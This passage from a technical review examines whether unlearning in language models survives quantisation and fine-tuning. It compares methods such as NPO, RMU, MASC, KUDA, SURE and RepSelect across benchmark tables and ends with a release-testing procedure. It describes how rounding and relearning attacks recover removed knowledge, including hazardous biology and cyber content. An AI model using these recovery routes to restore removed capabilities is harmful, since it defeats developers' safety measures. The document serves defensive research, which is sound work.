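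Quantisation also raised accuracy on RWKU, a benchmark in which models must forget famous people. Accuracy on questions about those people rose from 27.6% to 49.3% for the model unlearned with gradient ascent, from 36.1% to 42.7% for the one unlearned with NPO, and from 25.7% to 47.3% for the one trained to say that it doesn't know the answer. The original model scored 76.4% unquantised. These results confirm the direction of the effect but not its size, because the table doesn't include a quantised original and nobody has a reference model that never read about these people.

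### Methods that held up at 4 bits

Two papers from 2026 limit the finding. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) introduce MASC, which trains a LoRA adapter to weaken the model's preference for each next word of the forget set over other likely words. Training stops once this preference is gone for enough of the words. The researchers quantised the original model, the reference model and seven unlearned models to 4 bits. The table leaves out plain gradient ascent and plain NPO, which had scored zero on the retain set. SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't compare the model with its state before unlearning.

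| Model | News recall, unquantised | News recall, 4 bits | Books recall, unquantised | Books recall, 4 bits | Books questions, unquantised | Books questions, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.3 | 46.4 | 99.7 | 94.0 | 47.1 | 38.1 |
| Reference model | 20.3 | 20.1 | 14.5 | 14.0 | 30.3 | 24.4 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 0.3 | 7.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 29.0 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 6.3 | 39.4 | 0.0 | 49.2 | 23.3 | 36.0 |
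| SimNPO | 8.0 | 37.6 | 0.0 | 71.3 | 0.0 | 34.0 |
| RMU | 27.2 | 21.8 | 11.1 | 8.4 | 22.4 | 11.2 |
| MASC | 1.1 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 30.9 | 25.5 |

SimNPO and NPO with the KL penalty recovered strongly, which confirms the earlier result with another team's models. MASC didn't recover in this way, and on Books its recall score stayed far below the reference model's, while its score on questions stayed within about a point of the reference model's.

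The News result for MASC is weaker evidence. Quantisation raised its score on questions about the forget set from 19.4 to 28.8, still below the quantised reference model's 35.4. MASC had also lowered the retain-set score from 54.9 to 23.1 before quantisation, so part of its apparent forgetting may be general damage to the model. On Books, the retain-set score fell only from 69.1 to 65.3. Di Gennaro and colleagues report only forget-set scores at 4 bits, so it is unclear how well the quantised models work otherwise.

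*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports retain-set scores. KUDA changes one weight matrix in each of a few layers, chosen because they seem to store facts. It pushes the model's activations on the forget set away from their original values and filters out changes that would disturb those on the retain set. The table shows the results on MUSE.

| Measure | BF16 | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
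| Books: recall of forget set | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1.56 |
| Books: questions about forget set | 26.7 | 29.3 | 16.7 |
| Books: questions about retain set | 62.0 | 64.6 | 48.0 |
| News: recall of forget set | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.9 |
| News: questions about forget set | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| News: questions about retain set | 53.1 | 53.2 | 49.1 |

KUDA's 14-point drop on the Books retain set is about what quantisation alone causes on this corpus, so it gives little reason to attribute the model's forgetting to general damage. In Zhang and colleagues' earlier tests, the original model lost 16 points at 4 bits and the reference model lost 12 or 13. Fang and colleagues give no 4-bit scores for these two models, but the earlier figures are a reasonable substitute because both groups used the same quantisation procedure on what appear to be the same published models. KUDA's recall of 1.56 is also far below the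 quantised original's 85.3. Its membership inference result on Books did worsen at 4 bits, with the gap from the reference model growing from 17% to 29%, compared with 57% for the unquantised original.

KUDA's unlearning also survived quantisation on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. In three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, accuracy after unlearning was between 26% and 28%, and 4-bit quantisation lowered it slightly in each. Scores on MMLU, a general exam, fell by 2 to 4 points in two of the models and by nearly 8 in Llama 3.1.

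### When quantisation restored nothing

Xu and colleagues studied collapsed language models, mainly versions of Yi-6B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Quantisation did not restore these models, but brief fine-tuning often did. A developer who tested persistence only with quantisation would therefore have passed models that still held most of the knowledge.

Xu and colleagues explain the result by saying that quantisation changes the weights too little to bring back lost representations, but that can't be true of every collapsed model. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, RMU had lowered the retain-set score on Books from 66.9 to zero. Quantisation raised it to 41.8 and also raised recall of the novels from 14.2 to 50.5. For plain NPO on News, 4-bit quantisation raised the retain-set score from zero to 27.9.

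The size of the edit may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues produced this kind of collapse with long series of unlearning requests, and the changes from each request can accumulate. If the total change is large compared with the quantisation step, rounding preserves most of it, including the damage. The other experiment used NPO on a single forget set at a low learning rate. This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody measured both edits in the same way.

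### Rounding an adapter and rounding a merged model

Khan and Sohel got opposite results from two kinds of 4-bit test on the same methods. They loaded Llama 3 8B in the NF4 format and trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter to make it forget 20 of TOFU's invented authors. In the main test, they simulated 4-bit quantisation of the adapter, with a separate step size for each row of its matrices. In an appendix, they merged the adapter into the model, saved the result in BF16 and quantised it with the widely used program bitsandbytes. The table shows accuracy on questions about the forgotten authors.

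| Method | Adapter, unrounded | Adapter, simulated 4 bits | Merged, BF16 | Merged, INT8 | Merged, NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.028 | 0.262 | 0.070 | 0.110 | 0.014 |
| SalUn | 0.011 | 0.051 | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 0.008 | 0.151 | 0.043 | 0.071 | 0.003 |

Rounding the adapter brought back some of the answers. Khan and Sohel don't report a score for the quantised original model, but three methods that had failed to unlearn anything scored between 0.56 and 0.61 in the same simulation. Compared with those scores, the model trained with gradient ascent recovered a bit less than half of what it could have. Accuracy on the retained authors hardly changed, so rounding didn't improve the model in general.

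Real NF4 quantisation of the merged models instead lowered all three scores. The appendix tested what happens when someone loads a merged model in 4 bits, and the answers didn't come back, although Khan and Sohel say anyone can cause recovery with the one line of code that does this. People who run a 4-bit model with a separate adapter usually leave the adapter in 16 bits, so the simulated attack doesn't match common use either.

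One suggested explanation is that NF4 compresses the adapter's contribution further. This would be strange if the adapter suppresses the answers, because weakening it should bring them back. It would make more sense if the adapter had also taught the model about the authors, since compressing it would weaken both that knowledge and its suppression. General damage to the model is also possible, and the appendix gives no retain-set scores for the merged models that could rule it out.

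The 8-bit results in the main test don't support Khan and Sohel's conclusion that 8-bit rounding is harmless, because every method scored exactly 0.000, including those that had never unlearned. The NPO model, for example, had an accuracy of 0.636 unrounded, 0.613 at a simulated 4 bits and 0.000 at a simulated 8 bits, although finer rounding should do less damage than coarser rounding. The simulation used one step size for all the weights at 8 bits but a separate one for each row at 4 bits. A few very large weights may therefore have made the 8-bit step so wide that most other weights rounded to zero. A retain-set score at 8 bits would have exposed the problem. With a real 8-bit quantiser, two of the three merged models in the table scored higher on the forgotten authors than they had in BF16.

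The simulated results also vary with the random seed. With the same settings, SalUn scored 0.051, 0.147 and 0.102 on three seeds at 4 bits, although its unrounded scores were all close to 0.01. From the first seed alone, SalUn would have seemed nearly immune to rounding.

Recovery also depended on the dataset. Khan and Sohel say that it gets worse as the unlearning task gets harder, but their results don't support this. On questions about ten historical figures, rounding lowered the score after gradient ascent from 0.110 to 0.030. On MUSE News, where gradient ascent had barely worked, rounding changed the score from 0.480 to 0.459. Forgotten answers came back only on the third dataset, TOFU, where the effect also appeared in a second model, Mistral 7B, whose score after gradient ascent rose from 0.092 to 0.392.

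### Why the results conflict

Models edited with the same unlearning method can respond to quantisation in opposite ways. Quantisation raised the RMU model's recall of the Harry Potter novels by 36 points in Zhang and colleagues' experiment but lowered it by nearly 3 points in Di Gennaro and colleagues'. Both teams used the same corpus and began with models that scored almost identically. Before quantisation, though, Zhang and colleagues' RMU model scored zero on the retain set and Di Gennaro and colleagues' scored 60.8, so the edits were evidently very different.

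Their quantisers probably differed as well. At 4 bits, the original model's recall on News fell by 24 points in the first study and by 11 in the second, which suggests the second used a finer step. Di Gennaro and colleagues don't name their quantiser. A finer step would preserve more of every edit and make all the methods look more robust, but it can't explain why MASC remained robust while SimNPO, in the same table, regained most of its recall on Books.

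The size of the edit may explain that difference better. MASC used a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the rate in Zhang and colleagues' main experiments. The comparison is rough because MASC trains an adapter, while they changed the full weights, and the same learning rate can change the model's final weights by quite different amounts in the two cases. Khan and Sohel's adapters, trained at 0.00005, preserved the forgetting under real NF4 quantisation, which fits this explanation. KUDA changes only a few matrices, so each weight there may move further than if the change were spread over the model.

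A low learning rate can't be the full explanation either. MUSE's developers trained the original model on the Books corpus for five epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001, and Zhang and colleagues used the same settings to unlearn the corpus. Yet after 4-bit rounding, the original model kept most of what it had learned, with a recall of 85.3 compared with 13.6 for the reference model, whereas most of the unlearning was lost. One possible reason is that training changed the weights more than unlearning did, despite the matching settings. The KL penalty and NPO both limit how far unlearning moves the model, and ordinary training has no such limit. The teams could check this by reporting how far the weights moved in each layer, alongside the learning rate.

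After merging, the full model's much larger weights set the quantisation step size, so rounding can erase the adapter's update. Merging can also change the model before quantisation. In Khan and Sohel's table, it raised the gradient-ascent score from 0.028 to 0.070.

Finally, the benchmarks measure different things. Reciting a passage from a novel requires getting many words right in a row, whereas a TOFU question requires one short answer that the model may partly guess. The same amount of leftover knowledge can therefore produce a large recovery on one score and a small one on another, as it did on Books for gradient ascent with retain-set training.

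### Quantising a subtracted model

Khan and Sohel's main test includes a model edited by task-vector subtraction, but that model had forgotten very little before quantisation, so its 4-bit score can't show whether forgetting survives quantisation. A developer should run the quantisation test only after the unquantised model has passed a test of forgetting.

Zhang and colleagues discuss task vectors but do not test them. They suggest that methods of this kind may not be vulnerable to quantisation but generally forget less than gradient ascent. They describe subtraction as a method without fine-tuning. The edit itself involves none, but producing the vector requires fine-tuning, and the settings used for it determine how large the edit is.

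Cai and colleagues found that quantisation undid only a little of the forgetting from PerTA. This is the most relevant positive result, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many bits the model was quantised to. At 8 bits, it would match what Zhang and colleagues found for gradient-based methods, and at 4 bits, it would suggest that subtraction withstands quantisation better than those methods do.

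There is some reason to expect that the edit could survive quantisation. A vector made by fine-tuning on the forget set is the same kind of change as the one that taught the original model the Harry Potter novels, and that change survived rounding to 4 bits. A perfect subtraction would produce the reference model, whose recall stayed at about 14 after quantisation. The outcome of an imperfect subtraction is harder to predict. If the vector is short or λ is small, rounding could erase the edit as easily as it could a gradient-based one.

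The models that Rezaei and colleagues made from OLMo 2 7B would allow a fair test. On MUSE Books, both plain subtraction and MSA brought word-for-word recall close to the reference model's. Quantising these two edited models, the original and the reference model to 4 bits would show whether the unlearning survives, and whether it survives better with a vector from an earlier checkpoint than with one from the final model. Quantising an NPO model made from the same starting point would show whether subtraction holds up better than NPO.

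*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) provides software that could run such a comparison on models that handle both images and text. Its robustness tests include quantisation and relearning, and its methods include SMFA, which the paper classes as arithmetic because it builds the unlearned model by algebra on weights or weight changes. The paper also examines how far 13 scores can be trusted. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, on which TOFU's forget quality relies, was the best at telling models that had seen the target knowledge from models that hadn't, but it did less well after quantisation or retraining. BLEU, a simple measure of word overlap with the correct answer, was the most reliable overall. A developer testing a subtracted model after quantisation should therefore report BLEU or a similar score beside forget quality.

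### Floating-point formats

The 8-bit results above are for integer formats and may not apply to FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. In the most common version of FP8, the gap between neighbouring values is about 6–12% of the weight, except very close to zero. Near a weight of 0.02, the gap is between 0.00125 and 0.0025, larger than the INT8 gap of 0.0008 in the earlier example. Near a weight of 0.001, it is at most 0.000125, much smaller than the INT8 gap. An edit that falls mostly on small weights, as edits trained in BF16 often do, could therefore survive FP8 better than INT8, while an edit to large weights could do worse. This is only a calculation from the spacing of the values, so a developer who plans to release an FP8 model would need to run the test in that format.

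Yuan and Yuan's experiment with stochastic rounding used a 4-bit floating-point format, though with NPO rather than subtraction. Converting to this format brought the forgotten articles back in one model but not in the other. To predict whether the forgetting will last, a developer therefore needs to know both the format that users will run and how the training program rounded the weights when it made the edit.

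## Making the removal last, and what it costs

Quantisation tends to undo edits that are small and spread over many weights, while fine-tuning tends to undo edits that act on the same directions as ordinary text. Researchers have proposed remedies for both problems, but all were developed for unlearning by further training, so we can only infer whether they would work for task-vector subtraction. The remedies also reduce the model's general ability, in one case eliminating nearly all of it.

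### Larger changes in fewer places

Concentrating an edit in fewer weights helps it survive rounding because each change is larger relative to the quantisation step. In the earlier example, with a million weights edited by 0.0001 each and a step size of 0.01, the rounded change had a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with the intended one. Under the same assumptions, the similarity is √(δ/Δ), where δ is the size of each change and Δ is the step size. An edit of the same total length spread over 10,000 weights moves each by 0.001, which raises the similarity to 0.32. With only 100 weights, each moves by 0.01, a full step, so they all change bins and rounding adds no noise. Larger changes are also more likely to survive saving in BF16 and to move a weight out of the bin around zero.

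The difficulty is finding places where a large change removes the target without damaging much else. Zhang and colleagues made an early attempt with SURE (saliency-based unlearning with a large learning rate). SURE measures the size of the forget-set gradient for each module, such as an attention head or a feed-forward block. It then runs an ordinary unlearning method but updates only the 1%, 5% or 10% of modules with the largest gradients, at 5 to 20 times the learning rate used in the paper's main experiments. The table shows 4-bit results on MUSE Books. The quantised reference model scored 13.6 for recall, 24.1 on forget-set questions and 62.0 on the retain set.

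| Method, at 4 bits | Recall | Recall with SURE | Forget questions | Forget questions with SURE | Retain set | Retain set with SURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 17.9 | 0.0 | 33.7 | 4.8 | 51.9 | 46.2 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 75.6 | 16.4 | 34.6 | 28.4 | 51.3 | 35.5 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 66.0 | 0.0 | 31.9 | 24.4 | 53.2 | 43.2 |
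| NPO with KL penalty | 70.9 | 16.1 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 50.4 | 34.9 |

SURE stopped quantisation from bringing back the wording of the novels, but it lowered the retain-set score by 6 to 16 points. It also didn't always remove the content. With NPO and the KL penalty, the model could no longer recite the books, but it still answered questions about them as well as the quantised original did (36.8).

The worst side effect appeared outside both sets. With gradient ascent and retain-set training, SURE lowered the score on TriviaQA, a test of general facts, from 6.7 to zero. The score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, fell from 35.1 to 0.2. That is so far below chance that the 0.2 may be a fraction printed among percentages. MMLU, the general exam, couldn't have shown the damage, because the original model scored only 28.7% and guessing gives 25%. Zhang and colleagues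 blame the large learning rate, which biases the model towards the retain set, and warn that SURE is very sensitive to its settings.

Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, get larger weight changes by unlearning through LoRA. They train adapters of rank 16 to 128 at a learning rate of 0.0001 or 0.0007, and merge them into the model before quantising. They argue that a low rank concentrates the change and protects the model's other abilities, so the model can tolerate larger steps. But the change is concentrated in a few directions and still alters nearly every entry of the matrices the adapter is merged into. If the unlearning survives rounding, that is probably because the changes to individual weights are large. They don't report how far the weights moved or how many crossed into a different quantisation bin.

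Their results provide little evidence about recovery, because most of their models didn't recover at 4 bits even without LoRA. When they used NPO with retain-set training on all the weights, quantisation lowered recall of the novels from 54.6 to 41.2. LoRA mainly improved the ability that remained after quantisation. With LoRA, the same method lost less than 2 points on the retain set at 4 bits, from 59.7 to 58.1, while the fully fine-tuned version fell from 60.1 to 50.2. Recall of the novels was also lower with LoRA, at 20.3. But this model scored 36.6 on questions about the novels, compared with 36.4 for the quantised original, so it too had lost the wording but kept the content.

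Gradient ascent with a KL penalty did better. With LoRA, it brought both forget-set scores on Books to about zero, although a model never trained on the novels would score higher. The scores stayed there at 4 bits, with a retain-set score of 50.3, close to the quantised original's 51.1. LoRA hardly worked on News, where the quantised models had recall scores between 28 and 42, compared with 46 for the quantised original.

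Ranjan and colleagues select whole layers for unlearning. They divide the size of each layer's forget-set gradient by the size of its retain-set gradient and choose the layers where this ratio is high. If the model still reproduces too much of the forget set, they add the layer with the next-highest ratio and continue. Training combines a loss on the forget set, a loss on the retain set and a third term that pushes the outputs away from the original model's.

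On TOFU with a 1-billion-weight Llama, selecting layers reduced the measure of remaining memorisation from 58.0 to 12.4 on a scale of 0 to 100, but it rose to 20.4 at 8 bits and 24.4 at 4. With NPO and SURE combined, it rose from 16.0 before quantisation to 24.2 at 4 bits. Selecting layers therefore gave no advantage in forgetting at 4 bits, and quantisation undid more of its effect. It did preserve slightly more of the retain set, scoring 20.4 compared with 18.0 for SURE and 29.0 for the original model before quantisation.

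These figures may be unreliable. In the paper's comparison across datasets, every method has the same average scores on News (BBC articles) as on Books (Harry Potter), to the second decimal. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and it makes the small differences between methods hard to trust.

### Training with rounding in the loop

Another approach is to include quantisation in the training objective. Mishra and Mehreen do this indirectly in QUAIL, which works on the model's logits, the raw scores for each possible next token before the model turns them into probabilities. QUAIL adds a penalty to gradient ascent with retain-set training:

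(1/K) Σ max(0, ½ − |z′_k − z_k|)

Here K is the number of possible tokens, and z_k and z′_k are the logits for token k before and after unlearning. The penalty is positive until every logit has moved at least 0.5 from its original value, and then it is zero. Mishra and Mehreen argue that moving the logits this far requires weight changes large enough to cross a quantisation boundary.

Thousands of tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in a logit while every weight stays in its quantization bin. The model can also satisfy the penalty without forgetting anything, because adding 0.5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities the same.

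The results on MUSE News reflect this. With the penalty, recall after 4-bit quantisation ranged from 24.2 to 37.0 over ten settings, compared with 24.4 without it and 36.2 for the original model. The best setting therefore improved on plain unlearning by 0.2 points, and the worst was no better than the original model. Mishra and Mehreen highlight one setting for its nearly perfect privacy score before quantisation, but at 4 bits its score was the same as the original model's.

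Khan and Sohel put the rounding itself into training. Their method, DurableUn-SAF, minimises

−L_f(θ) − a·L_f(Q(θ)) + b·L_r(θ)

where L_f and L_r are the losses on the forget and retain sets, and Q(θ) is the model with its weights rounded to 4 bits. The first term makes the model forget, the second makes its rounded version forget, and the third protects the retain set. The number a sets the pressure on the rounded version, and b is normally a + 1.

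Rounding would normally block this kind of training, because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, which makes the gradient zero. Khan and Sohel use a standard trick, the straight-through estimator, which computes the loss with the rounded weights and applies the resulting gradient to the unrounded ones. The second term is off for the first 100 of 300 steps, then rises to full strength by step 200. Rounding only the adapter during training wasn't enough, as the 4-bit score on the forget set was 0.169. Rounding all the linear layers lowered the score to 0.044.

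The table shows their sweep over a on TOFU. With a = 0, the method is the same as their gradient-ascent baseline.

| a | Accuracy on forget set | Accuracy on retain set | Forget set at simulated 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.262 |
| 1.0 | 0.275 | 0.317 | 0.060 |
| 1.5 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.041 |
| 2.0 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.041 |
| 2.5 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.041 |
| 3.0 | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.044 |

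As soon as the 4-bit score on the forget set drops below 0.05, accuracy on the retain set falls to 0.045. The model answers almost no questions correctly about the authors it should remember, and does no better on them than on the forgotten ones. Results were nearly the same with three random seeds, so the method reliably causes this loss.

This also undermines its apparent resistance to fine-tuning. After 50 steps on general instructions, its accuracy on the forget set fell from 0.040 to 0.000, while the gradient-ascent model's rose to 0.436. Khan and Sohel present this as extra robustness. But a score of zero could mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model can't answer anything, and they don't report its accuracy on the retain set after the fine-tuning.

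### Whether the trade-off is structural

Khan and Sohel describe the collapse as structural. They claim that no method they tested could keep the forget-set score at or below 0.05, both before and after quantization to 4 bits, while keeping the retain-set score at or above 0.50. They attribute this to the two sets sharing the same weights, which would make it a limit on unlearning in general.

The paper's appendix contains a counterexample, in which SalUn met all three conditions with its published settings and one random seed, scoring 0.013, 0.564 and 0.044. On the two other seeds it kept even more of the retain set but missed the 4-bit limit by 0.005 and 0.006. These narrow misses suggest that SalUn is somewhat unreliable, not that the three conditions are incompatible. The ordinary methods also stayed below 0.05 in the test with merged adapters and real 4-bit quantisation, though that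 test lacks retain-set scores.

The collapse seems to come from this particular objective. With a = 3, the paper tested three values of b, the strength of the retain term. Accuracy on the forget and retain sets was 0.022 and 0.018 with b = 2, 0.040 and 0.045 with b = 4, and 0.307 and 0.314 with b = 6. The two scores rise together, so the objective does not separate the two groups of authors. In the paper's other experiments, methods such as SalUn could separate the same groups.

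The supporting theorem doesn't settle the matter, for the reason given earlier. KUDA and MASC, from the previous section, resisted 4-bit quantisation on MUSE Books while preserving most of their performance on the retain set. This is evidence against a general limit, though it doesn't rule out one specific to the TOFU benchmark. Robustness probably involves some trade-off, but it may not have to be as large as it is here.

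### Directions that fine-tuning restores slowly

An edit that survives quantisation may still be undone by fine-tuning. Resistance to fine-tuning seems to depend more on the edit's direction than on its size. Two papers from 2026 trace the problem to the way a model's activations vary from one text to another. Most of this variation lies along a few dominant directions, and the rest is spread over many minor ones.

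*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) examined what these directions represent in text about hazardous biology. The dominant ones corresponded to broad subject words such as "virus" and "outbreaks", and to common English words such as "the". Minor directions responded to much narrower content, such as a particular virus strain. Editing the dominant directions therefore damages harmless knowledge of biology, and almost any later training on biology will repair that damage.

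The same overlap occurs with simple facts. The gradient for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" was up to 84% similar to the gradients for facts about other capitals, but only 7–10% similar to those for facts such as water containing hydrogen.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measured how much unlearning changed each direction in Llama 3.1 8B and how much of the change fine-tuning then reversed. Gradient ascent mostly changed the dominant directions, and fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. It reversed much less of the change in minor directions. They also derive an approximate formula for the share that fine-tuning restores:

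1 − exp(−cσ²T)

Here σ² is the variance of the activations along the direction, T is the number of fine-tuning steps and c is a constant. If a dominant direction has 100 times the variance of a minor one, fine-tuning that restores 90% of the change in the dominant direction restores only about 2% of the change in the minor one. The formula treats the model as linear and assumes that the fine-tuning text varies in the same main directions as the forget set. It is consistent with the intuition behind FRAG, which favours edits to weights that the retain set hardly uses.

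Minor component unlearning (MCU) first finds the average direction of the activations on the forget set and the directions in which they vary most. It then removes these components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so training has to change what is left. MCU can be added to RMU or to MLP breaking, which is meant to make the output of certain layers unrelated to their original output.

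To test the method, they unlearned a set of questions, fine-tuned the model on 80% of them and scored it on the other 20%, which shared as little information as possible with the first part. The table shows results for hazardous cybersecurity questions. CIR is an earlier method by Sondej and Yang that removes dominant directions from the gradients instead of from the loss.

| Method | After unlearning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | MMLU (%) |
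|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| MLP breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP breaking with MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

MCU alone made little difference. Most of the improvement came from CIR, and adding MCU lowered the score after fine-tuning by another 5.6 points. The combination kept nearly all of the model's general ability, a much better trade-off than DurableUn-SAF's.

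A further test supports the explanation. When Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of middle-ranked or random directions instead, the scores after fine-tuning were 36.9% and 37.6%, about the same as without MCU. The benefit therefore comes from avoiding the dominant directions specifically. The number removed can also matter. On biology questions, removing between 4 and 32 directions helped, but removing only two left the model at 36.7% after fine-tuning, worse than the 29.7% without MCU. Xiao and colleagues did not test quantisation.

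### RepSelect

RepSelect applies the same idea to the weight update:

1. Train a temporary LoRA adapter on the forget set for one epoch, so that the model shows the unwanted behaviour clearly.
2. With the adapter switched on, add up the gradients for the whole forget set in each of the model's MLP (feed-forward) blocks.
3. Find the 512 strongest directions in these gradients and shrink them, with the strongest shrinking most.
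4. Apply the result to the weights as a single update, then discard the adapter.

A developer can save the update and rescale it to try different strengths without training again. Each run takes 5 to 20 minutes.

Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five other methods on three models and five datasets. They stopped each method once it had changed the model's predictions on Wikipedia text by a small fixed amount. They then fine-tuned each model for ten epochs on held-out harmful examples and recorded the worst result. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect's remaining reduction in the probability of unwanted answers was 4 to 40 times as large as the best competitor's. MMLU scores stayed within 1–2% of the original model's.

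Those factors are large partly because the competing methods achieved very little within the limit. On hazardous biology with Llama 3.1 8B, the original model gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.160 per token. NPO lowered this only to 0.136, while RepSelect lowered it to 0.017. The fine-tuning attack then raised RepSelect's figure to only 0.033. An attacker who knew how RepSelect worked and fine-tuned only in the minor directions raised it even less, to 0.023.

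RepSelect was much less effective on behaviour. It lowered the probability of responses that encourage animal abuse from 0.156 to 0.128, but the fine-tuning attack raised it to 0.178, above the original model's 0.156. That was still about 13% lower than in an original model given the same fine-tuning. Sondej and colleagues point out that a 13% reduction per token leaves only 0.1% of the original probability over a 50-token answer. But that figure applies to one exact wording, and a model can express the same abuse in many other ways. The weaker effect on behaviour matters for subtraction because its best results so far are on behaviours such as toxicity and sycophancy.

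Putting five examples in the prompt brought back almost none of the removed knowledge. On the biology questions, RepSelect scored 0.001, compared with 0.511 for NPO and 0.517 for the original model. Sondej and colleagues cover quantisation and fine-tuning on harmless data separately, in an appendix. They avoided the TOFU and MUSE benchmarks because these require fine-tuning the knowledge into the model before removing it, which may make unlearning look more robust than it is. Most tests of task-vector subtraction on facts use one of those two benchmarks.

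### What could carry over to subtraction

None of these papers applies its remedy to a task vector. The options below are therefore untested as ways to make a subtraction last.

Increasing λ is the easiest change because it needs no further training, but its side effects can grow much faster than its resistance to rounding. Quadrupling λ only doubles the similarity between the intended edit and the rounded one, while side effects that grow with the square of λ become 16 times as large. A larger λ also helps against fine-tuning, but the larger side effects would offset some of that benefit. A moderate increase above the point where the behaviour disappears seems sensible. Beyond that, the side effects probably outweigh the added robustness.

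The developer could confine the vector to a few layers by ranking the layers as Ranjan and colleagues do, freezing all but the best few, and fine-tuning only those on the forget set. If the vector keeps its full length but occupies only 4 of 32 equally large layers, each change is about 2.8 times as large. Fine-tuning only the selected layers should work better than making an ordinary vector and deleting most of its layers, because the changes in different layers may depend on one another. Leaving some layers unedited also limited the side effects in Pham and colleagues' image generator. PerTA is less suitable here because it shrinks every change and could make some too small to survive rounding.

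The options above try to make suppression harder to reverse. Model State Arithmetic, which computes its vector from an earlier checkpoint, might instead leave less to recover, because its vector is a better estimate of what the model learned from the forget set. The vector may also have larger entries, since the checkpoint hasn't yet learned the forget set. Nobody has shown how accurate the estimate needs to be for the forgetting to last.

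**Subtraction followed by a short robust unlearning run.** Subtraction could remove most of the behaviour, and RepSelect or a similar method could then remove some of what remains. After subtraction, the model may no longer show the behaviour, so gradients computed on it could target harmless features. RepSelect uses its temporary adapter to avoid this. A developer who has already made a task vector could temporarily add it back for the same purpose. The final update is likely to be small, so rounding only once, when saving, is especially important.

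A developer could also combine RepSelect with task-vector subtraction more directly, by shrinking the dominant directions in the task vector τ before subtracting it. RepSelect's update is already a fixed change to the weights that the developer can rescale, much like λτ. But τ comes from many steps of fine-tuning, so it isn't simply a gradient, and its dominant directions may contain most of what makes it effective. Subtracting the filtered vector might make the model forget less, though the forgetting might last longer.

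### A decision for an open-weight release

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of an 8-billion-parameter language model that can recite certain novels. The novels entered the training data late, and the developer has a checkpoint from before they were added. A vector from that checkpoint, combined with a retain vector to protect other abilities, is the option to try first because it has the best record of forgetting facts and text without much damage. It might also leave less of the novels behind in the weights. Without a suitable checkpoint, the developer could start with a vector confined to selected layers.

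Before running any tests, the developer should set limits. In this example, the recovered share R must stay below 10%, and the retain-set score may fall by at most 5 points. These numbers are arbitrary, but setting them in advance makes it harder to excuse a bad result. The developer has no reference model for calculating R, but can instead use the original model's recall of similar novels it never saw.

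The developer then runs four tests on the saved file:

1. Measure forgetting, the retain set and general ability, using only general tests on which the original model does clearly better than guessing.
2. Quantise the edited and original models to 8 and 4 bits with the programs that users are most likely to choose, and repeat the measurements.
3. Fine-tune fresh copies of both models on the retain set, on unrelated text and on part of the novels, measuring every few steps.
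4. Quantise the fine-tuned copies and measure again.

Each test needs at least three random seeds, because results can vary a lot between them, as SalUn's did.

Suppose the original model scores 95 for recall of the novels, the score for unseen novels is 15, and the edited model scores 18. R is then 3/80, or about 4%, and the edited model passes the first test. At 4 bits, the same three scores are 85, 14 and 42, so R is 28/71, or 39%, and the model fails. The developer checks the bin-change fraction, finds that rounding has erased much of the edit, and makes a new vector from the same checkpoint, limited to a few selected layers. The edited model's 4-bit score falls to 19, which gives an R of 7%.

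The new model also has to pass the first test again, because the larger changes may have damaged something. If it passes, the developer moves on to the fine-tuning test. Suppose training on the retain set raises the edited model's recall to 45, while the original stays at 95 and the unseen novels at 15. R is now 30/80, or 38%. Making the edit more resistant to rounding is unlikely to fix this, so the developer next does a short run of RepSelect and repeats all four tests from the beginning.

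If the novels still come back after quantisation, or after fine-tuning on the retain set or unrelated text, the developer should not release the weights. Ordinary users would restore the novels by accident, and the developer can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. It is less serious if the novels come back only after fine-tuning on part of them, because anyone who does that already has some of the text. If the removed material is hazardous knowledge, though, this kind of recovery should also stop the release, since an attacker could collect related material and fine-tune on it to recover the rest. The developer could still go back to the checkpoint and repeat the later training without the novels, or offer the model as an online service without downloads or fine-tuning.
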